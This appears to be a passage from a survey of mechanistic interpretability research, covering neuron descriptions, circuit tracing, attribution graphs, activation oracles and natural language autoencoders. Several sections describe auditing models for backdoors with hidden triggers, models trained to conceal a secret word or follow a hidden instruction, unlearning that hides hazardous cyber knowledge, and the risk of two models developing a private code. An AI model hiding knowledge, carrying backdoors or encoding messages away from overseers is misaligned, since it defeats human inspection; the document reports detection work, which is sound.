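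In the stricter simulation test, the judge model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers replaced the real activations with these estimates. They then compared the studied model's predictions with those it made when they ablated the neuron. In passages where the neuron was strongly active, the estimates undid 73% of the restorable damage from ablation. If ablation did 100 units of damage and at most 80 were restorable, the estimates would have undone about 58. The other 27% of the restorable damage remained because the description left out something about the neuron's behaviour or the judge failed to apply part of the description.

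The agents could also use a description to write new text that made a neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture what drives the neurons, because a description that merely fit old examples would be unlikely to produce a stronger new one. It is weaker evidence that a description is complete, because an agent that knew only about the Colorado mode could write such text without discovering that the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

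### What a neuron adds

Earlier work mostly labelled neurons by the texts that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output. They interpreted each neuron's output vector with the J-lens, a tool for putting a model's internal directions into words.

One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both in a prompt about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs alone, and an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention the name.

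Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, not of neurons or poles, so it can't be compared with Cammarata's 2% to 4%. It also covers only a neuron's output, not what activates it. The neuron for "John" has one job in terms of output, but someone who saw only that it was active could not tell whether the text was about hacking or the Bible. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had asked for explanations of both when a feature is active and what effect it has, and wanted the two to be consistent.

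Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The layers of a single model therefore seem to share a fairly stable code. Researchers had suspected that each layer used its own, which would make a dictionary for layer 10 useless at layer 20. Facts are more scattered. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though these generally represented concepts related to that fact.

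*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. It selected neurons by what activated them and what they added to the model's computation, without training or labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

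Neurons also helped show what further training had done to a model. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. Some of the retrained models had backdoors, meaning behaviour that appears only after a hidden trigger, and the comparison helped an auditor find what had been hidden. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

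### How many neurons each token needs

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) was the first detailed challenge to Goodfire's figures. The group objects that the companion paper took its sparsity figures from a single model. They tested 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each had to keep on each token when allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss.

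Dense models have no experts and compute every neuron on every token. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

| Family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
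|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At one second each, a person would need more than three days to go through the 286,000 neurons for a single token. So a model can use a smaller share of its neurons and still become harder to follow.

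These numbers don't contradict the claim that most poles have one main job, because the group counted neurons and did not try to label them. A defender of Goodfire could also question the budget of a 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so the same percentage is a smaller absolute rise for them (0.087 for a loss of 3, 0.058 for a loss of 2). Large models may therefore need more neurons partly because the test is stricter for them.

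The inneratom-ai group also recounted the neurons kept in the model that Goodfire had tested. Goodfire's researchers had left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. If its neurons are included, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed about 12% to stay within the same budget. That is substantially more than 7.8%, but still well below the 21.5% that the largest Gemma 3 model needed.

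The group is more cautious about mixture-of-experts models, where neurons' apparent selectivity may be an illusion. If the router sends an expert only medical text, every neuron in that expert will look as if it specialises in medicine, even if it would respond just as strongly to law or football. In two such models, the group sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting. The group hasn't yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, so the result may not carry over.

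inneratom-ai invited corrections, especially from Goodfire, but the post had no comments shortly after it appeared. The group has also promised a labelling study to test the 90% figure. That would address the main disagreement more directly than counting neurons does, particularly if several people labelled the same poles with the same cut-off and reported how often they agreed.

### Unusual texts and combinations of neurons

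Results like these also depend on which texts researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire publications, points out that people wanted interpretability to anticipate behaviour in new situations. The reply asks for tests on gibberish, on odd tokens known to make models malfunction, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and on invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. A neuron's rare modes are most likely to matter on texts of this kind, and a 2.9% average rise in loss could hide a much larger rise on a few of them.

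Researchers may disagree partly because they study different parts of the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model but not in its MLP neurons. The stream needs more compression because every layer shares it and it has fewer dimensions than a single MLP has neurons. Superposition everywhere would also create too much interference, and Linsefors doubts that correcting the resulting errors would be worthwhile. If Linsefors is right, a model can have both readable neurons and useful dictionaries, because the large dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet described the residual stream.

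Cammarata acknowledges that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for studying neurons individually. It finds that MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and it introduces a method for tracing circuits directly from one neuron to another.

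## Circuits in small and large networks

Labels for neurons and features describe individual parts of a network, but explaining an answer also requires knowing how those parts work together to produce it. Researchers have come closest to a complete account in small networks that do a single mathematical task, and their accounts of these networks are a useful standard for judging explanations of language models.

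### A network that adds with waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse engineered a one-layer transformer that does addition modulo 113. This is like addition on a clock, except that the numbers start again from 0 at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and computes a score for each of the 113 possible answers. It trained on only 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, but learned to get nearly all the others right too.

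The network places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It represents an angle by its cosine and sine. The number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network combines the angles of a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

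sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then compares the result with the angle of each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer always scores 1.

In the sum 100 + 20 at frequency 14, the number 100 is 14 × 100/113 turns around the circle, which is 12 full turns and 0.389 of another. The number 20 is 2 full turns and 0.478 of another. Without the full turns, the two add up to 0.867 of a turn, which is exactly where 7 is. But 15 is at 0.858 of a turn, so it scores almost as well. The network separates the two answers by adding up the scores from five frequencies. The table gives all five equal weight, although the real network's weights differ somewhat.

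| Frequency | Score for 7 | Score for 8 | Score for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this description in several ways. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. They replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas that each used one frequency, and the network's accuracy did not change. When they removed everything except the five frequencies from the scores, the loss fell by 70%, so the removed part was mostly harmful noise. When they removed the directions for these frequencies from the neurons' activations, the network did worse than if it gave every answer the same probability.

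The description also helped explain grokking, an abrupt improvement that comes long after a network has memorised its training examples. This network memorised its examples early on but got most other sums wrong until about 10,000 passes through the data. By tracking the five frequencies, the team found that the circuit had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400. The abrupt improvement came later, as training removed the memorised answers.

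Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the original account showed the MLP's inputs and outputs but not how its neurons computed one from the other. They explain this computation for a related network that uses a variant of the method to add modulo 59. Each neuron contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve, as in introductory calculus.

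Other kinds of network can learn the same trigonometry. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can lead to different circuits for the same task. Researchers therefore have to check each new network.

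In Creel's terms, these networks come close to having both functional and structural transparency, because people know the algorithm and most of how the weights carry it out. But working this out took a lot of manual effort, even for a network with fewer than 13,000 possible inputs.

### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Researchers can test how well they understand a network by trying to prove that it works. Anyone can prove that the two-neuron network gives the right distance for every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 by running it on all 10,000 pairs. Someone who knows that one neuron handles pairs where the first number is larger, and the other handles pairs where the second is larger, needs to check only those two cases. This proof is much shorter and also covers every other pair of numbers.

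Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a measure. They trained 151 small transformers, with attention but no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. They found that each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to. They used this to write computer-assisted proofs that a network gets at least a certain share of answers right.

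| Type of proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every input | About 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treats the paths through the network separately | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Uses the whole interpretation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are the same in each row, and their actual accuracy is 99.9%. The shorter proofs guarantee less accuracy because they must assume that whatever the interpretation leaves out does as much harm as possible. Assuming this is much stricter than ablating those parts. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues could prove higher accuracy for networks that their simplified description matched more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests an explanation for accuracy and simplicity together.

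The main obstacle is that small errors can build up from one layer to the next. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for this:

largest error after a layer = K × largest error before it + new error

K is the most the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 3 and each layer adds a new error of 1, the bound on the total error is 1 after the first layer, then 4, 13 and 40 after the next three. The errors in a real network may largely cancel, but a proof can't rely on this unless someone can show why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation for this that people could understand. If so, someone could have a good account of a network's algorithm and still be unable to prove much about its accuracy.

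The 2026 paper also describes a general recipe that would save researchers from writing a new proof by hand for each task. The recipe starts from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one dictionary for many layers. The test model, which writes stories, has 33 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3. The recipe produced useful bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model.

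### Training networks to be easier to trace

An ordinary network is hard to trace partly because each neuron connects to many others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models at OpenAI with most of these connections removed. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

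The models learned to write Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple choices between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task when every other part was fixed at its average activation. Each circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar overall loss. Removing a circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

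One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP has one neuron that is active on any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where that value raises the score of the matching mark. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

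In another task, the model had to close a list with either one bracket or two. It averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, which suggested that it would fail on long nested lists. Two opening brackets among 50 tokens give an average of 0.04, while one among 10 tokens gives 0.1, so a long nested list can produce a lower average than a short simple one. Gao and colleagues tried long nested lists, and the model did close them with too few brackets. Such lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability. Understanding the circuit let people anticipate a failure on an unfamiliar kind of input, which is what a safety inspector would most want from interpretability.

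However, the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce leading models, but hope to build a series of interpretable ones up to the level of GPT-3. They have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with small components that translate between the two models' activations. In one early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to output the other type.

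*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reported that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time. The zero weights are easy to explain because they mean there is no connection. These explanations bring sparse models closer to passing Lipton's decomposability test, which requires an explanation for every parameter. The paper did not find the same in ordinary models.

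### Splitting the weights into simpler pieces

Parameter decomposition tries to find simple pieces in the weights of a network after ordinary training. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simpler matrices, each of which detects one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, find features without showing how the weights compute them.

In the two-neuron network, the weights into h1 are (1, −1) and the weights into h2 are (−1, 1). We can treat them as one piece that computes x1 − x2, sends it to h1 and sends it to h2 with the sign reversed, or as two pieces, one for each neuron. With two pieces, the input (5, 2) needs only the piece for h1, because h2 is zero whether its piece is on or off. In both divisions the pieces add up to the original weights, which fits Williams and colleagues' view that there is no single true decomposition.

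A decomposition method needs some way to choose between such divisions. The first of these methods, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), used a great deal of memory because each piece was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the pieces smaller. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then extended the approach to a complete small language model. Their program looks for pieces that meet four conditions:

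- Together, they add up to the original weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Researchers can switch off the unneeded pieces in any combination without changing the output.
- Each piece is simple, which the program encourages partly by penalising pieces that the model needs on many inputs.

The last condition would favour two pieces for the two-neuron network, because each is needed on only about half of the inputs. The third condition guards against pieces that cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, switching both off leaves the score unchanged, even though each piece affects it. The program therefore searches for the combination of pieces that would do the most damage if switched off.

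The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. The program had room for 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. Giving the program more room didn't make it use more pieces, which is an advantage over sparse autoencoders, whose features tend to split as the dictionary grows. Many pieces had clear roles. One pair directed attention to recent tokens in several attention heads at once, so studying one head at a time would have revealed only part of the mechanism. The team also hand-edited the part of the model that predicts words for emotions.

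The pieces don't capture everything the original model does. With all of them switched on, the model predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With only the pieces marked as needed, it did as well as the original had after between 8% and 12%. The third condition was also only partly met. A 20-step search for damaging combinations changed the output moderately, but a 160-step search ruined the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such searches would be desirable, so it isn't clear how much resistance to expect.

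### From attention heads to attribution graphs

Researchers began tracing circuits in ordinary language models well before these methods existed. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer should be "Mary" (example from *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, 2026). They found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. One group copies a name to the end of the sentence, and another suppresses the name that appears twice. It was the largest circuit of its kind at the time, but the researchers' own tests showed gaps in the explanation. An attention head is also a large unit that may do many other things on other texts.

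Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed a more detailed method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how features led to one token in response to one prompt.

The researchers first build a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. In the cross-layer version, a feature detected at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, had 30 million features.

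In an 18-layer test model, the substitute chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The researchers had picked prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the substitute might have done better on easier ones. To study a particular prompt, they measure the difference between each real MLP output and its reconstruction, and add this difference back as an error term. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between tokens, at their values in the original model. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

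With these values fixed, we can calculate each contribution to a feature with simple arithmetic. For example, an earlier feature with an activation of 4 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 2. If another feature contributes −0.4 and an error term contributes 0.3, the total input is 1.9. The graph shows each contribution as an arrow.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes those with little influence on the output. This typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold but lowers the share of the behaviour explained by only about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows may remain. People then read the features, label them and group similar ones by hand, because no automatic grouping method worked well enough.

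Finally, the researchers test the graph on the original model. They change a group of features, often by reversing their activations, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. This step is essential because the substitute can match the model exactly on one prompt and still reach the answer in a different way.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for "36+59=" has several parallel paths. One deals only with the last digits. It includes a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which leads to features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the answer and lead to a feature for sums near 92. Features for both properties raise the score of 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

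Ameisen and colleagues checked that the paths were separate. Suppressing the features for a last digit disrupted the whole last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly unchanged. When they suppressed the feature for the 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the original tens digit. But suppressing the feature for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6. The graph correctly showed which part of the answer would change but was less reliable about what it would change to.

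This explanation is weaker than the one for the modular addition network, where a formula gives the approximate score of every answer to every possible sum. The graph for 36 + 59 convincingly outlines how the model reached one answer, although the team also studied how the features behave across all two-digit sums. Someone who had read only that graph could make a reasonable guess about how the model adds 46 + 29, but could say much less about how it multiplies.

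Addition is also a favourable case. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that the graphs gave the Anthropic team satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is the researchers' own judgement about prompts they chose, not a measure of how much of the model people understand. It suggests that the published examples are clearer than a typical graph.

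### What the graphs leave out

Because the method fixes the attention patterns, the graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues saw this when a model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" seemed to have little influence, and they suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended. For the sentence about John and Mary, a graph could show the model copying "Mary" without explaining why it attended to her name instead of John's. Gao and colleagues report that later work on attention has made progress but does not usually find simple circuits there.

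The error terms leave another gap, because they contribute to later features but the graph shows nothing leading into them, so an explanation can't be traced back past them. Extending the explanation from single prompts to the whole model is also difficult. The researchers can calculate a fixed connection between any two features, but many of the strongest connections join features that are never active together and so have no effect in practice. They can filter these out by measuring which features occur together, but the result then depends heavily on the texts they use.

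Small changes in wording can also change which features are active. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five families of open-weight models. They compared the 20 most active features before and after replacing one word with a synonym. In the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, only about 8 or 9 of the 20 stayed the same, compared with 16 or 17 for GPT-2's transcoder. In one example, paraphrasing a request about growing a pathogen culture activated features for workplace culture, which could mislead someone using the features to screen requests.

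Some of these changes probably reflect real changes in the model. Ladner and Althoff found that GPT-2 itself predicted a different next token after 21% of the synonym replacements. They retrained one autoencoder to stay close to the model even on altered inputs, which lowered their upper bound on its error by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that the feature would survive changes to the input. Their proof also covered only one layer, while an attribution graph depends on substitutes throughout the model.

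### Circuits made of neurons

In November 2025, Arora and colleagues, working with the research organisation Transluce, published a method for tracing circuits from neuron to neuron, which avoids the errors of a substitute. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement ("the keys are", "the key is"), a circuit of about 100 MLP neurons was enough to control the model's choice. They also used Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct to repeat an Anthropic study of how a model gets from a city to the capital of its state (from Dallas to Texas to Austin, for example). Their neuron circuits gave similar results to the transcoder features.

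A circuit for verb agreement can have a hundred neurons, while inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 per token. These figures come from different models and different tasks. inneratom-ai was trying to preserve the model's predictions for text in general, but a circuit for verb agreement only has to account for the choice between two forms of a verb. The model can need many other neurons to predict that a verb should come next, or which verb it should be.

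Researchers outside the large companies can now do this kind of work too. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making attribution graphs of popular open-weight models. But finding a circuit does not guarantee that researchers can control the behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that an intervention can fail because of things like the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a model compensate when researchers disable one. An intervention that works in one model may also fail in another.

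### What counts as a circuit

Researchers do not agree on a definition of a circuit. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe a feature circuit as a directed graph of the features that caused a particular output. Gao and colleagues define a circuit's nodes as individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where the model reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream, and its connections as nonzero weights. The circuit sizes that different teams report are therefore not comparable.

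| Work | Parts of the circuit | What it explains | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Attention heads | Which name completes a sentence | 26 heads |
| Gao and colleagues | Neurons and single channels | Which quotation mark closes a text | 12 nodes, 9 connections |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Transcoder features, tokens and error terms | One output for one prompt | Often hundreds of nodes after pruning |
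| Arora and colleagues | MLP neurons | Which form of a verb to use | About 100 neurons |

The circuit with 26 heads looks smaller than the one with 100 neurons, but each head contains tens of thousands of weights or more. How researchers divide a network into parts also affects any claim about how much of it they have explained. For example, someone might have described h1 in the two-neuron network and its connections to the inputs and output, but know nothing about h2.

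| What counts as a part | Parts in the network | Parts described | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole MLP | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| A hidden neuron | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| A weight | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| An input, hidden neuron or output | 5 | 4 | 80% |

The person's knowledge is the same in every row. In a large model, the figure would also depend on how accurately the circuit had to reproduce the behaviour and whether the researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero or to its average. Gao and colleagues could make their circuits as accurate as they liked by including more connections, so even one team using one definition could report very different sizes for the same behaviour.

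The sizes of circuits for different behaviours also can't simply be added together, because the circuits can share parts. Two circuits of 100 neurons each that have 60 neurons in common cover 140 neurons, not 200. If the circuits consist of different kinds of parts, such as attention heads in one and transcoder features in the other, there is no obvious way to work out the overlap.

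## Turning internal states into words

The neurons and features in a circuit start out as numbers, so a diagram of them explains little until someone labels them. People can label a few hundred by hand, but a large model has millions. Researchers therefore use language models to write the labels, and more recently they have built tools that describe a whole list of activations in words at once. Readers need to know how often these descriptions are right.

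### Labelling neurons automatically

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set out the usual procedure. For each neuron in the small model GPT-2, they collected passages that activated it strongly and showed them to GPT-4, along with the activation on each token. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. In a separate step, GPT-4 saw only the description and some passages, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations p and the real ones a:

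score = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and a score of 0 means they are unrelated to it.

A description of a feature can fit the inputs that activate it most strongly but fail on the rest. Chalmers points out that other bridges can also activate Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature. Suppose someone labels such a feature "the Golden Gate Bridge" and tests the label on eight passages.

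| Subject of the passage | Number of passages | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Other bridges | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Something else | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The label is wrong about four of the six passages that activate the feature, but it still scores 0.89. If the test left out the other bridges, the label would score a perfect 1. Descriptions can also be too broad, a fault that Bills's team noticed in the ones GPT-4 wrote.

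OpenAI reported in its announcement of the project that more than 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3%, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly. The 1.7% figure that Cammarata later contrasted with his own comes from a more generous measure. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did. Asking it to think of counterexamples and revise its first attempt helped, and the descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested in 2026 were much better.

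Even a perfect score would show only that a description predicts when a neuron is active. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The description "full stops" would score equally well whether the neuron made the model start the next word with a capital letter or helped it count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) therefore tested whether neurons activated on all the texts that referred to the concept in GPT-4's description, and on no others, and whether changing the neurons affected how the model handled that concept. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 had most confidence had high error rates in the first test, and in the second, changing the neurons had little or no effect on how the model handled the concept.

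### Asking questions about activations

Labels describe one unit at a time. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its input is a question in ordinary English, such as whether a text is positive, with a few placeholder tokens in front. At each placeholder, the researchers add one of the other model's activation vectors v to the oracle's own activations h, after rescaling v to the same length:

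new activations = h + |h| × v / |v|

The oracle outputs an answer in English. The researchers trained it on about a million examples with known answers, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and requests to guess the words before or after a passage.

It is hard to test an oracle fairly because activations carry a lot of information about the text that produced them. The oracle could work out roughly what the text was and answer from that, which would teach nothing new to people who already have the text. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested their oracles on knowledge that was in a model's weights but not in its prompt.

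One test used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. The oracle named the word correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a model followed a hidden instruction, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. A third test used models that had learned invented facts about 100 fictional people. Given activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, the oracles for open-weight models answered about 14% of questions about that person correctly, up from about 5% without training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly.

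These results show that the oracles extract real information, since a secret word is hard to guess, but the oracle was still wrong nearly four times out of five. It usually gave an answer anyway, because nobody had trained it to express uncertainty, so a user couldn't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists made-up details and vagueness among the remaining problems and describes attempts to reduce them with better training conversations and activations from several layers.

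### From activations to text and back

An oracle needs training examples with known answers, and nobody knows the full content of an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by using two models. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. The researchers train the reconstructor to be accurate and reward the verbalizer when the reconstructor succeeds. They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

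fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt vectors) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean vector)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the rebuilt vectors give an error of 3, the fraction of error removed is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This goal doesn't require the text to make sense to people, so the two models could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on summaries that Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. They also tested for a code by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse with these changes, so most of the information it used was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

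The descriptions have helped researchers make discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. Well before the reply began, the verbalizer's text repeatedly suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore searched for and found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

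Researchers can also edit a description to see how the model's output changes. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

However, the verbalizer's descriptions contain false claims about the text at what the researchers call a "substantial rate". The description of a passage about Korean historical records included a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and check anything important by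 other means. In one test, a grader used the descriptions to classify texts, and its accuracy rose only from 83% to 86% during training. A language model that could read the original text would probably have done well too.

More training does not reliably make false claims in the descriptions less common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. Chen (2026) reports in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting what a model would do. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that long training could make the descriptions worse for some auditing tasks. They did reduce the number of false claims by changing the method.

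Results also depend on which activations the verbalizer receives. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the verbalizer the difference between a model's activations before and after it learned a secret word. The resulting text revealed the word for most of the models. But this method requires a copy of the model from before it learned the word, which an outside auditor may not have.

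### The J-lens and J-space

Anthropic's J-lens needs no second language model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use it to find out which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. They calculate how a small change to the activations at one layer would change the final layer, both at the same token and at all later ones. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives one matrix J for each layer. To interpret an activation vector h, they multiply it by J and then apply the steps that the model normally uses to turn its final activations into word probabilities:

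word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the model's own table for turning activations into token scores, norm is a rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of single tokens.

The lens averages across texts because an activation can push the model towards a word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. If a direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.6 in one text and lowers it by 0.3 in each of two others, its average effect is zero. The lens therefore picks out directions that tend to favour a word across texts.

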